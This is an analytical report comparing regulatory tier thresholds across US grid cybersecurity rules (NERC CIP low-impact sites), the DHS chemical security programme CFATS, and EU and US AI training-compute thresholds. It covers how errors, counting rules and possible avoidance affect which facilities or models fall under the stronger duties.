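The team compared these methods with the existing duties. Owners of low-impact sites had to train staff in security, control physical access, limit electronic access to what was necessary, plan for incidents, and check laptops and memory sticks before connecting them. But they did not have to verify the identity of remote users who came through a permitted connection, so an attacker with access to one site might be able to move on to others. They also did not have to monitor all permitted traffic for malicious activity.

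The team recommended new controls but no change to the criteria. It reasonably argued that each low-impact system has little impact on its own, and that identifying and protecting every device would draw attention and money away from more important ones. Lowering the line from 1,500 MW to 500 MW would not reclassify most low-impact plants, because they are below 500 MW too. Stronger minimum requirements for systems below the line would reduce this risk more than moving the line.

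### The controls FERC added in 2026

FERC acted on the risk in two stages, first approving a rule in March 2023 on suppliers' remote access to low-impact sites. The rule took effect on 1 April 2026, which gave owners about three years to buy and install equipment. When FERC approved it, the commission's chair, Willie Phillips, said that the vast majority of grid assets were low-impact and that he expected their number to grow, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023).

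The broader change came with FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), which the commission issued on 19 March. For low-impact sites that outside networks can reach, owners must now plan to:

- authenticate remote users before they gain access
- protect passwords and other login information in transit
- detect malicious communications to or between sites.

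The detection duty covers all traffic in and out, while the earlier rule covered only suppliers' connections. FERC also expects the controls to make it harder for an attacker to reach medium- or high-impact systems through low-impact ones. In the segmentation formula, the controls should lower both q, the chance of a successful attack on a low-impact system, and c, the chance that the attack spreads to a second system.

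Two members of the public argued that the standard was incomplete. Tammer Haddad said requiring owners to detect intruders, but not to respond, would let attackers stay in a network. He also called for shared security centres and support for small utilities. Michael Ravnitzky asked for response deadlines and for compulsory network segmentation at low-impact sites, or an equivalent safeguard. FERC declined to add these requirements. It noted that owners of low-impact systems must already have incident response plans, and encouraged NERC to develop guidance on responses and timing. It also did not order a new study of threats to the low tier, because NERC already had similar work under way. The industry's trade associations supported the standard as written.

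FERC estimated that the paperwork would take each of 1,673 US entities 154 hours over three years and cost each $14,938, or about $25 million in total. It estimated that each of the 406 small entities among them would also spend about $19,000 once to implement the standard, for a total of $33,938 each.

If all 1,673 entities spent that much, the total would be about $57 million. The true figure may well be higher, because FERC's paperwork estimate is 154 hours for every entity, whether it has two substations or hundreds, and the order has no separate implementation estimate for large owners. Even so, the cost per owner is low compared with the possible loss of several plants at once.

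### A shrinking upper tier

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) concluded that most of the grid's operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, is now outside the medium and high tiers. The share inside them is smaller than it was ten years ago and is still falling.

This can happen without any owner trying to avoid the rules. Suppose twenty 100 MW solar farms replace a 2,000 MW coal plant that had one control system. The grid has the same capacity on paper, but it has lost one medium-impact system and gained twenty low-impact sites. If one generating company runs all twenty from a control centre, that centre is still at least medium-impact, because it controls 1,500 MW or more. If twenty owners each give the same equipment maker remote access, the maker may not be subject to the standards. NERC found that a large portion of today's generation,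 and perhaps nearly all new generation, allows remote access, including by outside companies that have not registered with it.

NERC gives no percentage for the share of equipment outside the higher tiers, so it is hard to say how fast that share is growing. Its ranking of risks rests on expert scores, which it describes as high, medium and low categories rather than precise measurements. A survey of the industry produced a similar ranking. The general trend is credible, because retiring large plants and building small ones must reduce the share of equipment that a fixed megawatt threshold covers.

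Some of the growing risks come from outside even the low tier, including from very large electricity users, companies that pool many small generators, and electric vehicle chargers. NERC proposes to keep monitoring them for now.

The roadmap's most immediate proposal for the low tier is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It is only a suggestion in the new standard, so a low-impact site could still accept a password alone. A July 2026 presentation published by Texas RE (2026), the regional body that oversees grid reliability in most of Texas, listed a near-term project to establish multi-factor authentication for interactive remote access to low-impact systems. NERC has not set fixed dates for each of the roadmap's recommendations, and FERC has asked it to report what it finds.

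## How well did the US chemical security programme sort facilities into tiers?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sorted facilities in the US chemical security programme, CFATS, into tiers, whereas power plant owners rate their own control systems against NERC's criteria and auditors check the ratings. DHS used a scoring model that relied on what facilities reported about themselves. In the early years the model was faulty, many reports were wrong and some facilities did not report at all. DHS had corrected much of this by 2018. Hundreds of facilities left the programme, some by cutting their stocks of dangerous chemicals, but there is very little evidence on whether this removed the danger or moved it elsewhere.

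### From the chemical list to a tier

In 2007 DHS listed 322 chemicals and gave each a screening quantity, the smallest amount that a facility had to report. For butane, which can burn if released, this was 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) at a concentration of at least 1%. For oxygen difluoride, which a thief could turn into a weapon, it was 15 pounds. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) describes what happened next:

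1. The facility filled in an online survey, the Top-Screen, giving its location, chemicals and quantities. It had 60 days to do so after reaching a screening quantity, according to CISA (2020), the DHS agency that later ran the programme.
2. The department's model scored the risk and either placed the facility provisionally in one of four tiers, with tier 1 the most dangerous, or released it from further duties.
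3. A facility with a provisional tier submitted an assessment of its vulnerabilities, and officials then confirmed or changed the tier.
4. The facility wrote a security plan, which inspectors checked on site before officials approved it.

The model covered three kinds of attack. In a release, the attacker releases the chemical at the facility and harms people nearby. In a theft, the attacker takes the chemical and uses it at some unspecified place. In sabotage, the attacker causes water to mix with a shipment, which gives off toxic gas in a medium-sized city. Only the release scenario took account of who lived near the facility. Site B in the earlier invented example, with its small stock next to a town, would have stood out only under that scenario.

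Crossing a screening quantity mattered less than crossing the grid's 1,500 MW threshold, because it only obliged a facility to fill in a survey, and about 80% of those that filed were ruled out on the survey alone. The expensive duties began at a certain risk score, which a facility could not easily work out in advance. Even GAO's auditors did not have access to the scoring tool. This made it hard to trim a stock to just under the high-risk line. But a facility that kept every chemical below its screening quantity could be fairly sure of staying out of the programme, so the published quantities still gave firms a reason to hold less.

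Some facilities, including public water systems, military sites and many port facilities, were exempt from the programme regardless of what they stored. In 2008 DHS also postponed the reporting deadline for farms indefinitely.

| Date | Facilities counted | High-risk facilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | About 37,000 that had filed since 2007 | About 2,900 |
| February 2018 | 29,195 scored with a revised model | 3,500 |
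| June 2023 | More than 45,000 that had filed since 2007 | 3,242 |

The 2018 row leaves out facilities that had filed at some point and were not scored again, which raises its high-risk share to 12%. Just over 40,000 facilities had filed by June 2018, which would put the share at about 9%, closer to the 8% in 2015 and the later 7%.

### A faulty scoring model

GAO examined the original model in 2013 and found that it left out much of what the programme's own rules required. It counted deaths and injuries but not economic damage. It treated every facility as equally vulnerable, regardless of its location or security. For the 90% of high-risk facilities that were in a tier because of the risk of theft, it used no information about the threat of attack, and for the other 10% it used information that was five years old.

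In practice, then, a programme that was supposed to sort facilities by risk sorted most of them by the harm their chemicals could do.

An outside institute reviewed the model in the same year and made 44 recommendations. DHS then rebuilt it with help from Sandia and Oak Ridge national laboratories. The new model estimated economic losses, used more realistic population maps, and better estimated the harm a given quantity of a stolen chemical could do. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reports that DHS had addressed or was addressing 39 of the recommendations, and that the other five needed a change in the regulation, which DHS had not yet proposed.

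Starting in October 2016, DHS asked existing facilities to file again and scored them with the new model. GAO's figures allow a comparison of the old and new results.

| Old result | New result | Facilities |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Same tier | 1,001 |
| High-risk | Different tier | 1,345 |
| High-risk | Not high-risk | 430 |
| Not high-risk | High-risk | 889 |
| New to the programme | High-risk | 265 |

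The figure of 1,001 is the total of 3,500 minus the other groups. Of the 2,776 facilities that had a tier under the old model, only 36% stayed in the same tier. If the new model is right, the old one wrongly included 430 of those 2,776 facilities (15%) and wrongly excluded 889 of the 3,235 existing facilities that belonged in a tier (27%).

These percentages probably overstate the old model's errors, because some facilities had changed their chemical stocks since they last filed. DHS named this as one of four main causes of the changes, along with three improvements to the model, but GAO doesn't give figures for each cause. The new model had also been reviewed more than the old one, which makes it more credible, though its scores could still be wrong. Still, changes in stock seem unlikely to explain most of the reshuffle, in which nearly two thirds of high-risk facilities moved.

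### Distances that facilities got wrong

A facility with a toxic chemical had to report its "distance of concern", the radius within which a cloud of the chemical could seriously injure or kill people. DHS used this distance to estimate how many people an attack might kill. Facilities calculated the distance themselves with an online tool from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and DHS checked their result only if it had already rated the facility high-risk.

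GAO recalculated the distances for a random sample of 475 of the 36,811 facilities that had filed, and compared them with the reported ones. It estimated that 4,173 of about 7,749 facilities with a toxic chemical, or 54%, had reported a wrong distance. Because the sample was small, the range around the 4,173 runs from 2,798 to 5,822. GAO's summary gives only the bottom of that range, as "more than 2,700".

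One facility with over 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported a danger zone with a radius of 0.9 miles, when the correct radius was at least 2.4 miles. Area grows with the square of the radius, so the true zone was at least seven times as large as the reported one. If people lived evenly across the area, the model would have counted at most a seventh of those at risk.

Many of the wrong distances were probably honest errors. The EPA's accident rules let a facility take account of dikes and enclosures that would hold back a spill, but DHS told facilities to ignore them because an attacker would release the chemical on purpose. A manager who copied the distance already sent to the EPA could therefore give DHS one that was too short by mistake. About 2,384 of the 4,173 wrong distances were too short, and the rest, more than 40%, were too long. Firms trying to escape the rules would have had no reason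 to report too long a distance. Some of the errors could still have been deliberate.

The errors affected the tiers much less than their number suggests. When DHS reran its model with corrected distances, only one facility in the sample might have been in the wrong category. That implies about 85 facilities across the whole programme, with a range from 2 to 543. GAO could not verify DHS's calculation. Distance was one of several inputs, and a facility in an unpopulated area stays low-risk even if its gas cloud would travel further than the facility reported.

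A gap in DHS's checks mattered more than the average error. DHS checked only high-risk facilities, so it could find one that had reported too long a distance, but it could not find a dangerous facility that had avoided the high-risk class by reporting too short a distance. Any tier that depends on firms' own figures needs checks below the threshold as well as above it, including tiers based on the training compute that AI developers report.

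DHS changed the method in October 2016. Facilities now reported only facts such as the quantity of a chemical and how they stored it, and the department calculated the distance. It also reviewed every facility with a reportable amount of a toxic chemical, identified 158 that could cause the greatest harm, and had reassessed all 158 by April 2018. Officials began to check nearly all surveys by hand and by February 2018 had rejected 1,956, from 1,799 facilities, mostly for common mistakes such as a wrong flammability rating.

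### Facilities that never reported

DHS could not sort a facility it did not know about into a tier, even with a better model and better checks. *Chemical Safety*, GAO's 2014 review of ammonium nitrate (a fertilizer that can also be used as an explosive), compared DHS's records with those of two states.

| State | Facilities found in any source | Filed with DHS | Did not file with DHS |
|---|---|---|---|
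| Texas | 189 | 52 | 137 |
| Alabama | 91 | 71 | 20 |

Many of the facilities that did not file were not required to. States and DHS counted different amounts and forms of ammonium nitrate, and farms were exempt. GAO did not have the data to separate these facilities from the ones that broke the rule. When DHS wrote to 106 facilities in Texas that looked as if they should have filed, many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the criteria.

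In a larger comparison in 2013, DHS matched its records against an EPA list to find facilities that had not filed, and wrote to about 3,300. Almost half had already filed, under records that did not match. Of the 1,056 that turned out to have to file, DHS rated 24 (2.3%) high-risk, with 44 still under review. The rate among facilities that had filed was about 8%, so most of the missing ones were not very dangerous. DHS kept looking, and by June 2018 it was reviewing 43 lists of possible non-filers from 34 states (Anderson, 2019, *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)*).

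The EPA list came from an accident-prevention programme that does not cover ammonium nitrate, so the comparison could not have found a plant whose main danger was ammonium nitrate fertilizer.

### West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off an ammonium nitrate explosion that killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The blast damaged three schools, a nursing home and an apartment complex. The town had grown towards the plant over the years, and a fixed screening quantity does not change when more people live near a site.

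DHS did not know that the plant held the fertilizer until the plant exploded. The company had reported 270 tons to the state of Texas on a 2012 inventory form, but it had not filed a Top-Screen with DHS.

Official accounts differ on whether the West Fertilizer plant had to file. DHS told GAO that it did not know for certain. The screening quantity for this kind of fertilizer was 2,000 pounds. Because the rule was aimed at theft, it counted only fertilizer in transport packaging, such as bags or tank cars. The plant kept some fertilizer loose in wooden bins, and DHS had not visited after the explosion to find out how the rest was stored. The federal Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) states that the plant had up to 120,000 pounds, about 60 times the screening quantity, and was required to file.

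The Board's account is more likely to be right. DHS later notified the company that it was not in compliance, the company filed, and DHS did not penalise it. A loaded railcar on the site may also have counted as packaging by itself. But the uncertainty shows how much a threshold can depend on counting rules. The same quantity of fertilizer could be reportable in bags but not in a bin, although it can explode in either.

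Filing probably would not have prevented the disaster. The Chemical Safety Board argued that a visit by DHS might have drawn attention to the way the plant stored its fertilizer. However, most facilities that filed were never rated high-risk, so they never had a compulsory inspection, and the programme's inspectors looked mainly at fences, alarms and access, not at fire safety.

The more directly relevant safety rules also had gaps. Neither the main federal rule on hazardous industrial processes nor the EPA's accident-prevention rule listed ammonium nitrate. The plant also held 34,000 pounds of ammonia, more than three times the threshold of the process rule, but that rule exempted the plant as a retailer because it earned over half its income from sales to final users. The EPA rule did cover the ammonia, but the company did not include fire or explosion among the hazards it identified under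 that rule.

Facilities faced little risk of a penalty for not filing. DHS could fine a facility up to $25,000 a day for defying an order, but GAO found that it had issued only two orders over a missing Top-Screen between the 2015 financial year and mid-2018. Those two orders and three others about security plans led to penalties of $38,692 in total. DHS preferred to help facilities comply, which probably encouraged late filers to come forward but gave other non-filers no strong reason to.

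### Did leaving the programme reduce the danger?

A high-risk facility could leave the programme by lowering its score. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics* lists the typical reasons for leaving: the facility removed the chemical, held less of it, switched to a weaker concentration, or was sold or closed. It doesn't give the number of facilities that left for each reason.

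The number of facilities that left the programme can only be estimated. The number of high-risk facilities fell from about 3,500 in January 2013 to about 2,900 in April 2015, and officials told GAO that about 600 were no longer covered. By June 2023 inspectors had made 4,691 of the visits that precede approval of a security plan, and 3,070 facilities had an approved plan. If each facility had one such visit, roughly 1,600 had left after an inspection. Repeat visits to some facilities would lower this estimate, which leaves out facilities that left before any inspection. It includes some that changed nothing on site but left because the new model rated them lower.

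Suppose a plant uses 120,000 pounds of a chemical a year and receives 12,000 pounds each time its tank is nearly empty. If the screening quantity is 10,000 pounds, the plant can get below it by ordering 6,000 pounds at a time.

| | Large deliveries | Small deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Largest stock on site | 12,000 lb | 6,000 lb |
| Deliveries a year | 10 | 20 |
| Chemical on the road in a year | 120,000 lb | 120,000 lb |
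| Must file a survey | Yes | No |

The largest release an attacker could cause at the plant falls by half, which reduces the danger to its neighbours from an attack. But workers connect hoses and open valves twice as often, and the same amount of the chemical still travels by road. The supplier may also keep the other 6,000 pounds at its own depot in another town until the plant needs it. That improves safety if the depot is remote and well guarded, but worsens it if the depot is a small yard that never files a survey.

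Replacing a chemical with a weaker solution is more likely to lower the hazard, because a tank of the same size holds less of the dangerous substance, though the plant may need more deliveries. Closing a site removes the danger there, but its customers may buy from another site that then holds more. A facility could also drop below the ammonium nitrate threshold by storing the fertilizer loose instead of in bags. That makes it harder to steal, which is what the rule was meant to do, but does not reduce the danger of an explosion on the site.

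The official data can't show which of these happened most. GAO notes that DHS confirmed a chemical was gone before dropping a facility that reported having none. But each survey covered one site, so it did not record where the chemical went. DHS also did not measure how much less vulnerable the remaining facilities had become. Some of the reductions must have helped, since a smaller stock limits the worst possible release. Estimating how much the programme reduced danger nationally would require delivery records and data on the stocks of suppliers and neighbouring sites.

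### Why nobody can test for clustering

The bank researchers could count banks on both sides of $10 billion because every bank publishes its total assets. But DHS's records begin at the screening quantity, so they would not show an excess of facilities just below it. A facility with 1,900 pounds of ammonium nitrate fertilizer, for example, did not have to report to DHS.

Other registers do not fill the gap. Facilities generally have to report ammonium nitrate to their state only once they hold 10,000 pounds, five times the DHS figure for bagged fertilizer, so state inventories can miss smaller holdings that the DHS figure covers. Texas also registers everyone who makes, stores or sells ammonium nitrate, with no minimum, but no source in Alabama did the same, and a register of names without quantities is not enough.

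Repeat surveys would have been the most useful evidence. By June 2023 DHS had received more than 108,000 surveys from about 45,000 facilities, an average of 2.4 each, so presumably many facilities had once held more than a screening quantity and later reported less. Researchers could have checked how many of these dropped to just below the threshold and whether they stayed there. But the records were security-sensitive, and DHS gave access only to people who had completed a training course. The records also would not have included firms that had kept their holdings below the threshold from the start.

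The Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA's public register of toxic emissions, has a similar gap. Facilities report to it only if they make or use more than a set amount of a chemical. A plant that cuts its use to just under that amount drops off the register, although it may still emit nearly as much as before. A fall in reported emissions can therefore come partly from plants that have stopped reporting, as well as from cleaner production.

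### After the programme lapsed

Since CFATS lapsed on 28 July 2023, no facility has had to report its chemicals, follow its security plan or admit inspectors. CISA told GAO in 2026 that it no longer has the means to collect the information needed to identify high-risk facilities, so the tier assignments are also out of date.

When regulators removed the $50 billion bank threshold, researchers could watch banks grow past it. The end of CFATS could have offered a similar test, because facilities that had held down their stocks to avoid the programme could now rebuild them, but nobody is collecting the figures that would show whether they have. CISA has not assessed how the lapse affected security. When GAO asked for the old programme data, CISA no longer had them in a form that GAO's auditors could review, and the auditors judged them too unreliable to use.

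CISA still offers facilities security assessments, training and exercises through a voluntary programme called ChemLock. It has cut back most on-site assessments for lack of staff. The number of active staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. Companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to contact. The agency's last completed assessment of risks to the chemical industry dates from 2015, and a new draft has been on hold since 2025 while the administration reviews the policy behind it.

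Both CISA and the companies regard the end of terrorist vetting as the most serious loss. When the programme lapsed, CISA was checking about 500,000 people with access to high-risk facilities against the government's terrorist watchlist, at a cost of about $500,000 a year. Over the life of the programme, the checks identified 13 people on the list. Companies can run ordinary background checks but cannot consult the watchlist themselves.

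GAO recommended in September 2026 that CISA find a way for facilities to have staff vetted voluntarily, and ask Congress for new powers if it needs them. DHS did not agree, replying that the framework for the old checks had expired with the programme. CISA officials said they could not predict how many facilities would join a voluntary scheme, which would have no tiers to limit its size.

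## Do AI developers avoid compute thresholds?

An AI developer could get below a compute threshold by training its model a little less, as chemical plants could get below a screening quantity by ordering smaller deliveries. The rules also leave some room to report a lower figure, because the legal total depends on which computations count. There is no public evidence that any developer has done either to avoid a law. But this is weak reassurance, because outsiders can only estimate the compute behind most models, and almost all the models in the public data came out before the EU's duties began.

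### What counts as training compute

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is unclear until regulators decide which parts of a model's development count towards it. A developer pre-trains a language model by running a large amount of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what the model has learned. It then fine-tunes the model on smaller, more specialised data. Another model may write some of the training material, called synthetic data. The developer also runs tests and experiments, some of which fail.

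Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) pointed out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that Executive Order 14110 was unclear about fine-tuning. On one reading, a developer could have pre-trained a model to just under 10^26 FLOP and then fine-tuned it without having to report it. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because fine-tuning at about that level raised performance by a statistically significant amount, roughly 2%. The laws now in force in the EU and California go further and count all of a developer's own fine-tuning.

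The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed rules for counting compute. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Providers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The table applies the rules to an invented model.

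| Work | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | In the EU total? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.6 | Yes |
| Running a larger model to write private training data | 0.5 | Yes |
| Training that larger model | 30 | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | 2 | No |
| Safety tests | 0.1 | No |

The counted items add up to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is just above the EU's upper threshold. If providers counted only computation that directly adjusts the model's parameters, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 and the model would be just below the threshold. The Commission uses this narrower count for its lower threshold of 10^23. If providers counted everything in the table, the total would be more than four times the upper threshold.

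Providers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. The compute behind publicly available synthetic data does not count, since a provider may be unable to tell that data from other public text. California's definition names fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications but not synthetic data, so developers there have less guidance on what to count.

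### Honest errors near the line

Providers can choose how to estimate their total. For many language models, they can multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the pre-training figure in the table. The alternative is to start from the hardware:

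compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of just under 10^15 operations a second. A developer running 10,000 of them at half that speed would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in about three weeks. If the chips actually ran at 60% of peak speed, the total over the same period would be 1.08 × 10^25.

The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. A model with an honest estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 may actually be above the 10^25 threshold, and one with an estimate between 10^25 and about 1.4 × 10^25 may be below it. As with the gas-cloud distances in the chemical programme, some models will end up in the wrong tier even though nobody tried to avoid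 the rules.

Providers must estimate a model's training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notice period begins then. If it is below, they must keep checking for as long as they develop the model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed that the duty to notify should begin when a developer commits resources to pre-training, and called for more clarity on how certain the developer must be that it will cross the threshold.

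### Reused models and shared work

Developers can train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", a technique called distillation. Under the Commission's rules, the compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total. The compute used to run the teacher to produce private training data presumably does count, as in the table.

Leaving out the teacher's compute is defensible, because one teacher can have dozens of students, and adding its compute to each would put many small models in the upper tier. But the student can gain abilities that its own compute total doesn't reflect. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that reusing models in this way can cut training compute by up to about 90%, and recommended that regulators adjust for it. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as if it had used up to 2 × 10^25. The Commission did not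 adopt such a multiplier.

A student model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the EU's upper tier whatever its compute, but in practice its provider may not have to notify the Commission. Article 52 of the AI Act requires notice of any model with such capabilities. However, until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, its Guidelines treat only compute thresholds as triggers for that notice. The Commission would probably have to discover the model and designate it.

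Under the Commission's approach, a developer that merges two models, or starts training from an existing one, has to count the compute that produced the earlier weights (most of a model's parameters). It doesn't have to count the compute used to train a teacher model that its own model imitates, although copying weights and imitating a teacher can both pass on an earlier model's abilities.

None of the rules count the compute a model uses to answer questions after release. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on answers can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. They wanted regulators to consider this too, which would be difficult because the amount depends on how customers use the model.

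Companies that train a model together can't each count only their own share of the compute, because the threshold applies to the model's total. If one company pays another to develop a model and sells it under its own name, the seller is the provider. If a consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator. Splitting the training between companies does not change what the finished model can do, whereas a power plant's owner can reduce the damage from an attack by separating the plant's control systems.

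### When does a company that modifies a model become its provider?

A provider can't restart the compute count by calling an improved version a new model. Under the Guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever the provider, or anyone acting on its behalf, does to it after the main pre-training run. An independent company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final Guidelines, notes that the final text applies this test only to downstream companies.

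Suppose a company modifies a systemic-risk model that its original developer trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is 1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| | Just under a third | Just over a third |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the modification | 9.9 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| Share of the original compute | 33.0% | 33.7% |
| Combined compute | 3.99 × 10^25 | 4.01 × 10^25 |
| Is the company now a provider? | No | Yes |
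| New duties under the model rules | None | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model, document the changes |

The two modified models differ by half a percent in total compute, and their capabilities would probably be nearly the same. Yet only one company takes on the upper tier's duties, because the Commission presumes that a systemic-risk model modified on this scale also has high-impact capabilities. The Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risks. For smaller changes, it seems to rely on the original developer's risk assessment.

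A modifier often won't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it can't find or estimate the figure, it must use a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company in the left-hand column would become a provider after all. For other general-purpose models it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, based on the 10^23 threshold, which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still described as current in July 2026.

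The one-third rule leaves a small gap just above the 10^25 threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company modifies it using another 2 × 10^24. A single developer that had used the combined 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the Commission. But neither company has upper-tier duties, because the original model is below the threshold and the modification used only 22% as much compute as the original. A single modification can't extend the gap beyond about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule is only indicative, and the Commission could still treat the second company as a provider if its changes were significant.

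The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifications that reach a third of the original model's training compute as exceptional for now. The rule therefore matters mainly for the future, as developers use more compute to modify models.

### How many models are near the thresholds?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It estimated the training compute of 25 of them and judged the other eight from indirect evidence, such as the developer's hardware and the model's quality.

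| Estimated training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.9 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2.0 to 4.9 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 5.0 to 9.9 × 10^25 | 4 |
| More than 10^26 | 2 |
| More than 10^25, no figure given | 8 |

Epoch found another 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule out. The number above the threshold could therefore be as high as 55, or somewhat lower than 33 if some of the nine models in the top row of the table are below it.

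Epoch calculates the compute directly when a developer publishes enough detail, such as the size of the model and its data. Otherwise it often infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch checked this method on models whose true compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, which really took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama-3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24. Both models were below the EU line, but the method put them above it.

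Only two models on the list are above 10^26. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, is clearly above it, but Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 is the closest model below, at 6.4 × 10^25, and would be above 10^26 if that estimate were too low by a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80.

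### Could clustering show up in these data?

No published study appears to have tested whether AI models cluster just below a compute threshold, as economists have done for banks. Such a test would be unlikely to find clustering with the data available.

If researchers knew the exact compute of 20 models close to the 10^25 line, they would expect about 10 to be below it without clustering. Chance alone would put 14 or more below it about 6% of the time, and 15 or more about 2% of the time, so they would want to see at least 15, or 75%, before suspecting avoidance. Among banks near $10 billion, 77% of observations were below that amount after the rules took effect. A test on 20 models could therefore barely detect an effect as strong as the one at banks, and would probably miss a weaker one.

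Errors in the compute estimates make avoidance even harder to detect. If several developers kept their models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and researchers inferred the compute from test scores with errors as large as Epoch's, nearly half of those models would seem to be above the threshold. The excess of models just below it would mostly disappear.

Epoch looked for models above 10^25, so its list, like the chemical programme's records, begins at the threshold and leaves out most models just below it. The list also ends around August 2025, when the EU's duties began. Developers could have prepared earlier, since the Act was already law, but the list is better evidence of the market before the rules than of developers' response to them.

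The AI Office is in a better position to run the test. Providers of general-purpose models above and below the 10^25 FLOP threshold have to document the computing resources they used and show the documents to the office on request. The office could therefore compare developers' own figures on both sides of the threshold, though some models would be missing because open-source providers below it are exempt. The office has not yet published a comparison.

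### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Each earlier GPT model had used more than the one before, so the drop might look like avoidance. Outside estimates put GPT-5 at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. The two figures differ by less than Epoch's average error for estimates based on test scores, but Epoch still considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more.

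Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to engineering and competition. Until about 2024, developers typically used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stages of training. Extra post-training became much more valuable once developers found ways to make models reason through problems. Epoch estimates that a developer could now cut pre-training by about 90% and still match the earlier performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million.

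OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 instead, but larger models take more time and compute to experiment on. Epoch believes OpenAI lacked the time, because customers had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023 and rivals were ahead in areas such as coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch is unsure how much that mattered. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a similar explanation, reporting that the big AI companies spent heavily on experiments to find efficient training methods before committing to long runs.

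Epoch does not mention regulation, but it was working from outside OpenAI and could not know every reason for the decision. The timing and the thresholds are stronger evidence that OpenAI was not avoiding regulation. GPT-5 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold, so making it smaller than GPT-4.5 spared OpenAI none of the EU's duties. That is below the 10^26 threshold in both the federal reporting order and California's SB 53, but President Trump had already revoked the order and California's governor had not yet signed the bill. OpenAI might have anticipated a new state law, but neither measure imposed a duty on it at the time.

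Epoch also expected GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released, to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it used more for experiments. Under the EU's counting rules, most of that extra compute would not count if staff only learned from the experiments.

### Is it worth staying below the line?

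Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argued in 2024 that a compute threshold gives providers a reason to optimise their models to fall below it without necessarily making them safer. As with banks, a developer benefits from staying below the threshold only if it would lose less by staying smaller than by complying with the duties.

Nobody has published an estimate of what the EU's upper-tier duties cost that is comparable to the estimates for banks, so this example uses an invented figure of $10 million a year per developer. OpenAI was expected to spend about $9 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, according to the projections that Epoch used. The duties would add about 0.1% to that budget, which is a poor reason to release a weaker model in a competitive market. For a company whose only large model costs $30 million to train, the duties would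 add a third to that cost.

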